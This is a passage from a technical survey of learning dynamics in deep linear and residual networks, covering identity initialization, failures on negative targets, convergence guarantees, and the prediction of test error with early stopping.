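The identity start is faster in every row, and learning no longer happens in stages. At time 0.5 both modes are about 90% of the way to their full strength, and the loss has fallen from 2.1 to 0.05 in one smooth drop. The plain network has learned almost nothing by then. Stage-like learning needs a small start, so a linear network with one-layer skips is a poor choice for studying it.

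Skip connections don't speed up learning in directions that the target maps to zero. A small plain network already has u ≈ 0 there, while a network that starts at the identity has u = 1 and must reduce it to zero. Because du/dt = −2u², u = 1/(1 + 2t), which takes 49.5 time units to fall to 0.01. Both layers shrink more slowly as u approaches zero. A small start is therefore better for low-rank targets in many dimensions.

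Depth does little harm to training. With ten layers and s = 3, gradient descent starting from the identity with a learning rate of 0.01 comes within 1% of the target in eight steps. Deeper networks learn faster but need smaller learning rates, and these two effects cancel, as in the previous section.

Random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, share this property with the identity. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks on MNIST from such matrices and found that learning time did not grow with depth. It did grow when they started from random Gaussian matrices scaled to preserve the length of a typical vector. The product of many Gaussian matrices stretches a few directions enormously and flattens the rest, while a product of orthogonal matrices still preserves length. If the starting product is O, redefining the hidden directions turns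 the orthogonal start into an identity start for the target OᵀM, so the results for the identity start apply to a rotated version of the task.

### Targets that the identity start cannot reach

Change the target strength to s = −1 and start both weights at 1. The equation du/dt = 2u(s − u) now gives

u(t) = 1 / (2e^(2t) − 1)

which is 0.07 at time 1 and 0.009 at time 2. The learned strength falls towards zero and stays there. The loss drops from 2 to ½ and flattens, and nothing in the curve distinguishes this from ordinary convergence. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, points out that gradient descent with small steps does this from any start with equal positive weights. To reach ab = −1, one weight has to change sign while the other does not, and two equal weights with equal gradients can never separate.

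The same thing happens with matrices. *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations* (Bartlett, Helmbold and Long, 2018) shows that if M is symmetric, all layers stay equal to one another and keep the eigenvectors of M throughout training. Each eigenvalue of the whole network is then the L-th power of a single number. If L is even, this power is never negative, so an eigenvalue of −λ in the target leaves a loss of at least λ²/2 at any step size. *A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2018) gives the same bound. If L is odd, training with small steps also fails because the shared number stops at zero, but a large step can jump past zero. For example, three layers with s = −1 and a learning rate of 0.6 reach −1. Nar and Sastry found that the failed runs end at the closest matrix to M that has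 no negative eigenvalues.

Layers near the identity can represent the target. Rotating the plane by 180 degrees gives M = −I, which ten layers can produce by rotating 18 degrees each. But Bartlett and colleagues proved that gradient descent starting from the identity does not find such solutions, even with a penalty on each layer's distance from the identity.

Rotations by smaller angles show how the failure sets in. Suppose M rotates the plane by an angle θ. Two layers that start at the identity always compute a scaled rotation, which a complex number u can represent, and their equation is

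du/dt = 2|u| (m − u)

where m is the complex number for M. The point u moves in a straight line from 1 to m, and slows down where the line passes close to zero. Covering 99% of the distance takes 2.6 time units for a rotation of 90 degrees, 4.7 for 170 degrees and 7.0 for 179 degrees. At exactly 180 degrees the line runs through zero, and training stops there.

Random noise in the starting weights lets training escape eventually. Wu and colleagues started from (0.999, 1.001) with s = −1. The balance law keeps b² − a² at 0.004, so u slowly crosses zero and comes within 1% of the target at time 8.9, approximately. Shamir proved that with one unit per layer and weights near 1, the number of steps grows exponentially with depth. His experiments with 25 × 25 layers and M = −I showed that this can happen in wider networks too, although Wu and colleagues note that with starting noise of variance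 1/(25L) the number of steps grew only polynomially.

Their remedy is to start the last layer at zero and the others at the identity. In the two-weight case this is the point (1, 0), where u = 0 and the imbalance is 1. Positive and negative targets are then equally easy to reach, and u comes within 1% of a target of −1 at about time 2.6.

Adding embedding and unembedding layers without skip connections can also help. *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets* (Zou, Long and Gu, 2020) keeps these two matrices fixed and trains only the layers between them. Even with the extra width, gradient descent can still fail if the embedding copies the input into the first few hidden units and the unembedding reads from the same units. Another choice is for the embedding to copy a single input x into two hidden units and for the unembedding to subtract the second from the first. If the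 layers between them start as the identity, the network's initial output is 0. Swapping the two hidden units flips the sign of the output but leaves identity layers unchanged, so the network learns target slopes s and −s equally fast.

These failures and remedies are all due to the initialization, so a plain network that starts from the same matrices fails or succeeds in the same way.

### A skip around two layers

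The blocks that worked in practice span at least two layers, and no change of variables removes the skip from them. A two-layer block computes x + A_2A_1x, and shifting A_1 and A_2 by constants cannot produce the added x without also producing other terms. A plain network can reproduce the block only with a wider hidden layer, in which extra units carry x forward.

For a single mode the block gives u = 1 + ab, where a and b are the trained parts. The loss is

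½((s − 1) − ab)²

This is the loss of a plain two-layer network whose target is s − 1. The saddle at a = b = 0 remains, and training from small weights starts near it. If s = 3 and ab starts at 0.0001, the residual network learns half of the correction s − 1 by time ln(2/0.0001 − 1)/4 ≈ 2.48, while the plain two-layer network in the previous section learned half of the full mode by time 1.72. The residual network starts with a lower loss, 2 instead of 4.5, but its plateau lasts longer because the correction is smaller than the full mode.

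Skip connections also change the order of learning, because the network now learns the modes of M − I, largest first. A mode with s = 1.5 needs a correction of only 0.5 and takes 8.5 time units to get halfway there. A direction that the target ignores needs a correction of −1 and gets halfway sooner, at 4.6. A plain network already has the ignored direction right, and it learns the mode with s = 1.5 next after the mode with s = 3. Measurements of learning order in a residual network should therefore compare strengths with 1 and, if the target is not symmetric, use the singular vectors of M − I.

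Negative targets no longer need special treatment. For s = −1 the correction is −2, and a block with a = 0.01 and b = −0.01 learns it as fast as a block with a = b = 0.01 learns +2. A block with a = b = 0.01 would fall back to the saddle when the correction is −2, but a random start with many hidden units contains weights of both kinds. If several blocks started exactly alike, the strength of each would stop at zero. Random differences in size prevent this, because the strength of the block that started largest crosses zero first.

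Now stack R such blocks, so that u is the product of R factors 1 + a_k b_k. While all the trained weights are small, each block follows

da_k/dt ≈ (s − 1) b_k, db_k/dt ≈ (s − 1) a_k

The other blocks do not appear in these equations, because each of them multiplies its input by almost exactly 1. The product a_k b_k grows as e^(2(s−1)t) regardless of how many blocks there are. More blocks also leave less for each one to do. With s = 3 and every a_k b_k starting at 0.0001, the network learns half of the correction at these times:

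| Blocks | Trained layers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.48 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.61 |
| 50 | 100 | 1.19 |

A plain network with 20 layers, each starting at 0.01, stays on a plateau for about 2 × 10³⁴ time units. Skip connections replace its saddle of order 20 with ten separate saddles of order 2. The step size also does not have to keep shrinking with depth, because the curvature at the balanced solution is bounded. It is 4 for one block and approaches 2s² ln s, or about 20, as the number of blocks grows.

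*Demystifying ResNet* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2016) reached the same conclusion from the second derivatives of the loss at the point where all trained weights are zero. With two-layer blocks, second derivatives that mix weights from different blocks are zero there, so each block has its own matrix of second derivatives. For a linear network with white inputs, the eigenvalues of this matrix are plus and minus the singular values of M − I. The ratio of the largest to the smallest in absolute value is the condition number, a standard measure of how hard a surface is for gradient descent. It does not depend on depth, and for strengths 3 and 1.5 it is (3 − 1)/(1.5 − 1) = 4.

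Skips around three or more layers work less well in their analysis. All second derivatives of the loss are zero when the weights are zero, because the loss changes only when every layer in a block changes. A three-layer block fits s − 1 with a product abc. If each weight starts at 0.01 and s = 3, the plateau lasts about 50 time units. Li and colleagues tested block length on CIFAR-10 in nonlinear networks with a fixed number of weights. Beyond about 400 layers, only the networks with two-layer blocks kept improving with depth.

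Li and colleagues found that with one-layer blocks, the condition number at zero grows without limit with depth, and concluded that such a skip is essentially no skip. In the one-mode case with s = 3, the eigenvalues are 2 and −8 with ten layers, and the −8 becomes −98 with a hundred. But zero is not a saddle for one-layer blocks. The slope there is large, and the ten-layer network finishes training in eight steps. Linear networks can therefore train fast despite a poor condition number at zero, so it cannot be why He and colleagues found one-layer skips useless. Li and colleagues warned that deep linear models may give the wrong intuition on this point.

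### Narrow layers and branch scales

The width of the layers inside a block can change which maps a network can compute. Suppose the target has strengths 3 and 1.5 along two directions, and the block's hidden layer has one unit. Without a skip connection, the network has rank one, so it learns the stronger mode and leaves a loss of 1.125. With a skip connection, it computes the identity plus a matrix of rank one, so it corrects the stronger mode by 2 and leaves a loss of 0.125. If the strengths are 3 and 0, the plain network does better. It fits the target exactly, while the residual network needs two corrections, can make only one, and leaves a loss of 0.5. Plain and residual networks with a narrow layer therefore differ in which maps they can compute as well as in where training starts.

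Many designs also multiply the trained part by a branch scale β, so that a one-layer block becomes W = I + βA. The change of variables still works, but the overall map now moves β² times as fast. One factor of β arises because A has a weaker effect on the output, and the other because the gradient with respect to A is smaller by the same amount. With β = 1/√L, this cancels the factor L in the one-mode equation:

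du/dt = u^(2−2/L) (s − u)

The largest stable learning rate then hardly depends on depth. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) reports the same pattern in wide, randomly initialized linear residual networks. As depth grew, the best learning rate changed by several orders of magnitude with β = 1 but barely changed with β proportional to 1/√L. The change at β = 1 is larger than the factor L above because the randomly initialized trained parts also amplify the signal at every layer.

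In a two-layer block, βab grows at a rate proportional to β instead of β², and the curvature at the solution also falls in proportion to β. A smaller β makes the plateau last longer but allows proportionally larger steps, so the number of steps stays about the same. The rule for adjusting the learning rate with depth therefore differs between one-layer and two-layer blocks. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derives different depth rules for one-layer and longer blocks in wide networks, and tests them on GPT-2-style transformers, whose blocks contain several layers. The best learning rate stayed stable as depth increased under the rule for longer blocks, but drifted under the one-layer rule.

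Some networks train the scale. *ReZero is All You Need* (2020) illustrates this with a toy network that multiplies its input by (1 + αw)^L, where all layers share the weight w and the scale α. With α fixed at 1 and w starting near 1, the learning rate has to shrink exponentially with depth. Training α from 0 avoids this and takes far fewer steps to converge. Part of this advantage comes from the starting point, since the fixed-scale network begins at about 2^L but would begin near 1 if w started near 0. Training the scale also turns each one-layer block into a product of two trained numbers, like the two-layer block above, but the numbers start at 0 and 1 instead of at two tiny values. This imbalance keeps the network away from the saddle, so it learns both positive and negative corrections without a plateau.

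## When training with skip connections is guaranteed to succeed

A linear residual network that starts at the identity learns some targets in a few steps and never reaches others, such as −1. In *Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, Hardt and Ma (2018) proved that, near the identity, linear residual networks with one-layer blocks have perfect solutions and no bad critical points (points with zero gradient that are not global minima). They did not prove that gradient descent stays near the identity, and most later theorems address that gap.

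### Good solutions near the identity

The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Let γ be the largest absolute value of ln σ over the singular values σ of the target M. Hardt and Ma's first theorem requires M to have a positive determinant and the network to have at least 3γ layers. A perfect solution (I + A_L) ⋯ (I + A_1) = M then exists in which every layer satisfies

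‖A_l‖ ≤ (4π + 3γ)/L

The deeper the network, the closer each layer can be to the identity. The simplest case is a symmetric target M with positive eigenvalues, where each of the L layers can be the L-th root of M. If the eigenvalues lie between ½ and 2 and L = 100, each layer scales the eigenvectors of M by factors between 0.993 and 1.007.

For other targets, Hardt and Ma write M as a rotation, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. Because M has a positive determinant, they can choose rotations without reflections. In suitable coordinates, a rotation in many dimensions turns several separate planes, each by at most 180 degrees. Spreading the rotation over q layers leaves each layer within π/q of the identity. The proof uses 2q layers for each rotation and p layers for the stretch, whose layers are each within 3γ/p of the identity. Setting π/q equal to 3γ/p, with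 4q + p = L, gives the bound.

If every layer stays within distance 1 of the identity, the target must have a positive determinant, because each layer has a positive determinant and determinants multiply. Hardt and Ma call this condition harmless because adding a random coordinate b to each input and −b to each output flips the sign of the target's determinant. But for the one-dimensional target −1, this produces −I in the plane, the 180-degree rotation that training from the identity also fails to learn. The added coordinate ensures that a solution with layers near the identity exists, but it doesn't help gradient descent find it.

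### No bad critical points near the identity

The second theorem is that every critical point is a global minimum in the region where every ‖A_l‖ is at most some τ below 1. For white inputs, the gradient for layer l is the error W_L ⋯ W_1 − M multiplied by the transposes of all the other layers. Since W_l = I + A_l and ‖A_l‖ ≤ τ, each layer preserves at least a fraction 1 − τ of any vector's length, so every layer is invertible. The gradient can therefore be zero only if the error is zero.

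Keeping track of the sizes gives a lower bound on the gradient. Each of the L − 1 other layers costs at most a factor of 1 − τ, and summing the squares over all layers yields

‖∇E‖² ≥ 2L (1 − τ)^(2L−2) (E − E_min)

Inputs that are not white multiply the right-hand side by their smallest variance.

The plain network has no such guarantee at zero weights, where every layer's gradient is zero because it is a product that includes another layer's zero matrix. In the residual network, this point corresponds to A_l = −I, which has norm 1 and so lies outside the region. The theorem also holds for a plain network whose matrices stay within τ of the identity, because the two networks have the same loss surface, shifted by the identity.

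Results that cover the whole loss surface are weaker. Zhang (2020), in *Depth creates no more spurious local minima*, proved that every local minimum of a plain linear network trained on squared error is global, without the assumptions on the data that Kawaguchi's proof needed. This result does not rule out saddle points, which Hardt and Ma exclude only close to the identity.

### What the gradient bound is worth

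Take a target with singular values between ½ and 2 and a network with 100 layers. Then γ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the first theorem gives a solution with every norm at most (12.57 + 2.08)/100 ≈ 0.15. Setting τ to this value in the gradient bound gives

2 × 100 × (1 − 0.146)^198 ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹²

Hardt and Ma define the loss without the factor ½, which doubles this to about 10⁻¹¹. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared gradient, so the bound guarantees only that it halves within about 140 billion units of time. The theorem rules out bad critical points but guarantees almost nothing about training speed.

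The guarantee is this pessimistic mostly because of its constants, which Hardt and Ma did not try to optimise. Any M with a positive determinant is a rotation times a symmetric positive definite matrix, so each of the 100 layers can apply a hundredth of the rotation and a hundredth of the stretch. Bartlett and colleagues use a similar split, which they call a balanced factorization. Each layer then turns by at most 1.8 degrees and stretches by at most 0.7%, which puts it within 0.038 of the identity. The factor rises from 5 × 10⁻¹² to about 0.09, and the guaranteed halving time drops to 8 units.

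Even with better constants, the bound applies only while the weights stay inside the region, and Hardt and Ma note that their theorem does not guarantee this. For example, when M = −I in the plane and the number of layers is even, all layers start at I and shrink together towards zero. Each ‖A_l‖ approaches 1, the factor (1 − τ)^(2L−2) tends to zero, and training stalls even though a perfect solution lies inside the region.

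### Gradient descent from the identity

Bartlett and colleagues proved that training converges when the target is already close to the identity. While the layers are near the identity, the loss falls exponentially, and because the steps shrink with the loss, each layer moves only a finite total distance. If the initial loss is small enough, training finishes before any layer has moved far. The proof allows an initial loss of at most about 0.0007, so if the target differs from the identity in only one mode, that mode's strength must be within 4% of 1.

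*A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* gets further with a simpler observation, that any singular product is at least σ_min(M) away from M, where σ_min(M) is the smallest singular value of M. If training starts balanced and closer to M than that, and the loss never rises, the product can never become singular. When training starts from the identity, this condition covers targets in which one mode has any strength between ½ and 2 and the others have strength 1. The distance grows as more modes differ from 1, though, so a target with a hundred modes of strength 0.9 falls outside the condition, because its distance from the identity is 1 and its smallest singular value is 0.9.

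For symmetric positive definite targets, Bartlett and colleagues do not require this closeness. The layers stay equal, so with a learning rate of at most 1/(L(1 + ‖M‖²)), each eigenvalue of a layer moves steadily from 1 towards the L-th root of the corresponding target eigenvalue without overshooting. If the target's eigenvalues lie between ½ and 2, each step at the largest such rate closes at least 5% of the remaining gap. About 90 steps therefore shrink the gap a hundredfold at any depth.

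A target M that is not symmetric counts as positive if uᵀMu > 0 for every non-zero vector u, meaning that M turns every vector by less than 90 degrees. Rotations by acute angles are examples. For these targets, the guarantee applies to a modified algorithm. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves the overall map to the nearest one that satisfies the positivity condition with a fixed margin, then refactors it into balanced layers. Ordinary gradient flow can succeed even when the target is not positive. For example, two layers starting from the identity learn a rotation of 170 degrees.

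For symmetric targets, positivity does mark the boundary between success and failure. A target with eigenvalues −λ, −λ, 1, …, 1 has a positive determinant, so Hardt and Ma's theorem guarantees a solution with each layer near the identity if the network has enough layers, but training does not find it. Forcing each layer back to within a fixed distance of the identity after every step does not help when the number of layers is even. When the number is odd, large steps can let training escape, but not if that distance is at most 1.

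### Exponential time in narrow networks

Training from random starting weights can eventually reach a negative target, but Shamir proved that a plain network with one unit per layer may need training time exponential in its depth.

His first theorem covers Xavier initialization, a standard scheme that here draws each weight from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the weights are Gaussian, their average absolute value is about 0.8, so the absolute value of a product of 50 weights averages around 10⁻⁵, and most draws give a much smaller product. Every gradient contains such a product. Except with exponentially small probability, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in the depth L, even if the learning rate also grows exponentially with depth, as long as it doesn't grow too fast.

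The second theorem covers weights that start near 1, as in a linear residual network with small trained parts. All the weights first fall together. By the time 50 of them have reached 0.7, their product is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and each weight decreases slowly until one crosses zero. Then the other weights grow again and training finishes. Shamir also proved that an exponential number of steps suffices under mild conditions, so this is close to the worst case.

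Wider networks can avoid the exponential slowdown, but not always. If the target and all starting matrices are diagonal, a wide network is a set of separate one-unit networks and the theorem still applies. In Shamir's 25 × 25 experiments, training from Xavier weights slowed exponentially in the same way, but starting with larger noise around the identity removed the slowdown. He attributes this to a matrix usually being able to go around the flat region, while a single number must pass through zero to change sign. He found the exponential slowdown uncommon with other targets.

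### Starts that work for every target

Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by starting the last layer at zero and the others at the identity. Under gradient flow their guarantee is

E(t) ≤ e^(−2t) E(0)

for every target and every depth. The proof uses the balance law. At the start all neighbouring layers are balanced except the last pair, where W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ = I + W_LᵀW_L, and this relation holds throughout training. Multiplying out the layers below the last, with P = W_{L−1} ⋯ W_1, gives

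PPᵀ = (I + W_LᵀW_L)^(L−1)

Therefore, no singular value of P can drop below 1. The gradient of the last layer is the error times Pᵀ, so it is always at least as large as the error. This argument holds even if the layers move far from the identity.

"Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Residual Networks" proves that gradient descent with discrete steps reaches a loss of ε in a number of steps proportional to L³ log(1/ε), if every layer is at least as wide as the input. The constants are loose. With one unit per layer, a target of −1 and 100 layers, the theorem requires a learning rate below 4 × 10⁻⁹, so halving the loss takes roughly 350 million steps. In the paper's experiments with tuned learning rates, the number of steps grew roughly as √L for the target −I and in proportion to L for random targets. On a six-layer network with target −I, training from near the identity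 escaped the saddle in only two of five runs within the allotted steps, while training from the paper's initialization never slowed down.

Zou and colleagues start every trained part at zero, between their fixed embedding and unembedding matrices. Suppose the inputs are white, the embedding has all its singular values equal to α, and the unembedding has all of them equal to β. Their condition for convergence then becomes

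αβ ≥ C √(E(0) − E_min)

for a constant C. Larger matrices help only if the initial loss does not grow with them. If the unembedding reads the same hidden units that the embedding writes to, the initial output is αβx, and the two sides grow together. If it reads different units, the initial output is zero, and a large enough αβ satisfies the condition for any target. This needs d + k hidden units for d inputs and k outputs. Gaussian random matrices of width m fall in between: αβ is about m, while the initial output grows only as √m, so a width of order kd is enough.

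In the proof, every ‖A_l‖ stays below 0.5/L. This is Hardt and Ma's region with a much smaller radius, τ = 0.5/L, so the factor (1 − τ)^(2L−2) never drops below 1/e. However, the layers barely change when αβ is large, which moves the network towards lazy training. The guarantee also covers stochastic gradient descent, but small batches require a larger width.

For inputs that are not white, the width required with Gaussian matrices is of order krκ², where r is the rank of the data and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero input variance. Du and Hu's earlier theorem for plain networks with Gaussian weights required a width of order Lkrκ³. Zou and colleagues suggest that this gap may partly explain the advantage of residual networks. In their experiments, the residual network trained equally well at every depth, while the plain network trained worse as layers were added. But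 the plain network started from Gaussian weights and the residual network from the identity, so both the experiments and the theorems compare starting points.

### Random starts in plain networks

Guarantees for ordinary random initial weights have been much harder to obtain. In *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025) proved convergence for plain networks of four square layers that start from small Gaussian weights. They assume that all singular values of the target are equal, and they add a penalty that keeps neighbouring layers balanced. They describe it as the first such result for deep linear networks outside the lazy regime.

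With real weights, training from a random start succeeds with probability close to one half. When the layers are exactly balanced, gradient flow cannot change the sign of the determinant of their product, because a mode changes ever more slowly as its strength approaches zero. Exact balance makes the proof manageable but also prevents this sign change. Half of random starts have the wrong sign and so never reach the target. With complex weights, a mode's strength can go around zero, and training succeeds with high probability. With a skip connection, the product starts with determinant 1, so the initial sign is no longer random, but it is correct only for targets with positive determinant.

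| Source | Start | Target | Width | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | All layers at the identity | Initial loss below a small constant | Input size | Polynomial in depth |
| Bartlett and colleagues | All layers at the identity | Symmetric, positive definite | Input size | Polynomial in depth |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Scaled identity, correction after each step | uᵀMu > 0 for all non-zero u | Input size | Polynomial in input size |
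| Shamir | Xavier, or all weights near 1 | Negative number | 1 | At least exponential in depth |
| Wu and colleagues | Identity, last layer zero | Any | At least input size | Order L³ log(1/ε) |
| Zou and colleagues | Identity between fixed outer matrices | Any | d + k, or order krκ² if random | Order κ log(1/ε) |
| Luo and colleagues | Four plain layers, small random weights | Equal singular values | Input size | Polynomial, for about half of real starts |

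### Blocks of two layers

None of the results in the table covers the blocks that worked in practice, which span at least two layers. Hardt and Ma's second theorem fails for these blocks at zero weights, the most natural starting point, because a two-layer block still has a saddle there. For a single block, Zhang's theorem at least rules out bad local minima, since the loss equals that of a plain two-layer network with target M − I.

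Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, proved more. Consider one input, one output and many hidden units, and let u be the average over the hidden units of incoming weight times outgoing weight. Let p and q be the averages of the squared incoming and outgoing weights. Gradient flow, with time scaled to the width, gives

du/dt = (p + q)(s − u), with p + q = √(g² + 4u²)

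where g never changes during training. With one hidden unit, g is the imbalance |λ| from the two-weight network, so a balanced unit has g = 0 and can get stuck. A wide layer with random weights of variance σ² has g ≈ 2σ² even though its two layers are balanced on average, because its units have both combinations of signs. Since p + q is at least g, the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2gt), whatever the sign of the target. For matrices, a gap between eigenvalues plays the role of g.

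The guaranteed rate can be far below the actual rate. With σ = 0.01 and s = 3, the network reaches half strength at about time 1.8, but the bound only guarantees this by about time 3,500. The bound does not account for the growth of p + q during training, which ends the plateau.

This guarantee also holds for a single residual block, with M − I as the target. For deeper linear residual networks, Zhang and Peyré apply the argument to each layer and obtain exponential convergence only if the products of the other layers stay well-conditioned, which they note does not always happen. For example, when two identical wide blocks are trained towards a target of −1, their strengths shrink together towards zero without crossing it, even though each has a positive g, and the loss never falls below ½.

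## Predicting test error during training

The theorems of the previous section concern the training error. A network with zero training error can still do badly on new inputs, because noise in the examples distorts what it learns and a small training set does not cover some input directions. For a linear network, the solutions for the training curves give formulas that include both effects and predict the test error at every moment of training.

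### How noise distorts the teacher's modes

Lampinen and Ganguli use a teacher M with a few modes and add noise to its outputs. The training set has as many examples as input dimensions, and the inputs are orthonormal, which makes them white. The student therefore trains on M̂ = M + Z, where Z has random entries with variance 1/(number of input dimensions). With this scaling, a mode's strength s is also its signal-to-noise ratio.

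Random matrix theory describes the singular values of M̂ when the matrix is large. Let c be the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, with c at most 1. Noise alone produces a band of strengths between 1 − √c and 1 + √c. A teacher mode stands out from the band only if s is greater than c^(1/4), and it then appears in the data with strength

ŝ = √((1 + s²)(c + s²)) / s

which is always larger than s. The noise also rotates the mode's directions. Let r be the cosine between the true and the noisy input direction, multiplied by the same cosine for the output direction. For a square matrix the formulas reduce to ŝ = s + 1/s and r = 1 − 1/s². A mode with s = 3 appears with strength 3.33 and r = 0.89, and one with s = 1.5 appears with strength 2.17 and r = 0.56. A mode with s = 1 or less is lost in the band, which runs from 0 to 2.

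If the student's starting weights line up with M̂, each mode follows the one-mode curve, but towards ŝ instead of s. The errors, as fractions of what a student that always outputs zero would get, are

training error = Σ (u_i − ŝ_i)² / Σ ŝ_i²

test error = [Σ_signal (u_i² + s_i² − 2 r_i u_i s_i) + Σ_noise u_j²] / Σ_signal s_i²

The training error sums over all modes of M̂. In the test error, a noise mode has a true strength of zero, so anything the student learns of it adds to the test error. For a signal mode, the best value of u is r·s, which is below both s and ŝ, and u passes this value during training on its way to ŝ.

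### When to stop

This example uses a square teacher with one mode of strength 3 and keeps only the strongest noise mode, which has strength 2. In a two-layer student, both modes start at u0 = 0.0001.

| Time | Signal mode | Noise mode | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 1.77 | 2.67 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
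| 2 | 3.16 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 2.5 | 3.33 | 1.05 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The best time to stop training is about 1.77, when the signal mode reaches r·s = 2.67 and the noise mode has barely started to grow. After that, the training error keeps falling while the test error more than triples. Most of the increase comes from the noise mode, and about a tenth from the signal mode overshooting. A network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 99 noise modes instead of one, and if it trains to the end, its test error is about 11, far worse than always outputting zero.

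Early stopping works here because the signal is stronger than the noise, so it grows first. With s = 1.5, the signal appears at 2.17, just above the noise mode at 2, and the best test error is 0.77. Smaller starting weights separate the two modes further. When the student has learned the s = 3 mode, the strength of the noise mode is roughly proportional to u0^0.4, so making u0 a hundred times smaller cuts that strength to about a sixth.

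With several signal modes, no single stopping time is best for all of them. For strengths 3 and 1.5, the ideal values are 2.67 and 0.83, which would give a test error of 0.31. Gradient descent overshoots the ideal value for the stronger mode before it learns the weaker one, so its test error cannot fall below about 0.34, even if it learns no noise modes. Lampinen and Ganguli point out that a direct method does better: compute the singular value decomposition of M̂, shrink each mode that stands out from the band to r·s, and drop the rest.

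They compared the formulas with simulated students that had 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 50 outputs, learning from teachers with one or three modes. Students with aligned starting weights followed the predicted curves closely. Students with small random weights lagged behind the predictions because their weights first had to align with the modes, but their lowest test error was almost the same. The lag was greater in a network with four weight matrices, where alignment takes longer, but the lowest test error again hardly changed. The theory therefore predicts the lowest test error more accurately than the time at which training reaches it.

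When the number of examples P exceeds the input dimension N, every mode of the teacher behaves as if its strength were √(P/N) times larger. Quadrupling P therefore makes a mode of strength 1.5 as easy to learn as a mode of strength 3 with the original number of examples.

### One output and unevenly sampled inputs

A year earlier, Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, had solved a case with a single output and random inputs. A random sample is never exactly white, so it contains more data along some input directions than others. Let λ_i measure the amount of data along direction i (an eigenvalue of XXᵀ, where the columns of X are the training inputs). The teacher's weights have variance σ_w², the student's starting weights σ_0² and the noise σ². For a one-layer student, the test error is the average over i of

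(σ_w² + σ_0²) e^(−2λ_i t) + (σ²/λ_i)(1 − e^(−λ_i t))²

plus σ², which no student can avoid. The first term is what the student has yet to learn, and the second is the noise it has fitted.

Set σ_w² = 1, σ_0² = 0 and σ² = 0.2. A direction with λ = 1 contributes 0.17 at its best moment and 0.2 at the end, so overfitting does little harm there. A direction with λ = 0.01 contributes 0.95 at its best moment and 20 at the end. The student needs hundreds of time units to fit that much noise, which is why stopping early avoids it. The best time for a single direction is

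t = ln(1 + λ σ_w²/σ²) / λ

This gives 1.8 for λ = 1 and 4.9 for λ = 0.01, so any one stopping time is a compromise. Even so, early stopping came within 3% of the test error of a well-tuned penalty on the squared weights, which is the lowest any method can reach in this Gaussian setting.

The number of directions with a tiny λ depends on the ratio of the number of examples P to the number of inputs N. When P = N, some λ are arbitrarily close to zero, and overfitting is at its worst. With half as many examples as inputs, the smallest non-zero λ is about 0.09, and the weights don't change along directions with λ = 0, so they fit no noise there. Advani and Saxe call these directions the frozen subspace. A model with more parameters than examples can therefore overfit less than one with equal numbers of each. Simulations with 300 inputs and 150, 300 or 600 examples matched the predicted curves.

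Uneven input variances can also hide the teacher later in training. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) studies a one-layer student with as many outputs as inputs and a teacher with one mode. In its main example, half of the input directions have λ = 1 and half have λ = 0.01. The teacher's mode emerges from the noise band as the student fits the well-sampled directions. Later the student fits the poorly sampled ones, which amplify the noise up to ten times, and the band widens until it covers the mode again. This happens only at intermediate teacher strengths, since a weak mode never emerges and a strong one stays outside the band. When the inputs have equal variance, a mode that has emerged stays visible, so early stopping is not needed to find the teacher, though it still improves the error.

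Large starting weights do lasting damage when examples are scarce. With little noise, Advani and Saxe's formula for the best achievable test error is approximately

(σ_w² + σ_0²)(1 − P/N) + σ² for P < N

With half as many examples as inputs (P = N/2) and σ_w² = 1, small starting weights give an error of 0.5 above the noise. Starting weights as large as the teacher's raise this to 1, which is no better than always outputting zero. Larger starting weights increase the error because training never changes the student's random starting weights in the frozen subspace. This effect disappears when P is larger than N.

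Advani and Saxe then described the training of deep linear networks with one output and small starting weights using one number per input direction, plus one that sets how fast all the others change. The frozen directions remain frozen at any depth. Depth makes the starting weights harder to choose, however, because small ones put a deep plain network on a plateau, while large ones worsen its test error when data are scarce.

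### Random labels and shared tasks

Networks can fit random labels, but they usually take longer than with real ones. Lampinen and Ganguli attribute the delay to the signal being spread over many modes. For example, suppose a 100 × 100 teacher has one mode of strength 10, which appears in the data with strength 10.1. A two-layer student learns half of that strength by time 0.57. If the outputs are replaced with random numbers of the same total variance, the variance of the strong mode spreads over all 100 modes. The strongest mode then has strength 2.8, and the student doesn't learn half of it until time 1.81.

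The delay is largest at the beginning of training. Advani and Saxe calculated that the time a one-layer student takes to fit noisy labels almost perfectly grows only with the logarithm of the noise. If the smallest non-zero λ is 0.1 and the target training error is 0.01, cutting the signal-to-noise ratio from 10 to 0.1 raises the time from about 15 to about 35. Slow early progress is thus a better sign of random labels than failure to fit them.

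The same theory covers two tasks learned together. Lampinen and Ganguli trained a student on two tasks that shared the same inputs but had separate outputs. They proved that how much one task helps the other depends on the strengths of the two teachers and on how closely their input directions agree, but not on their output directions.

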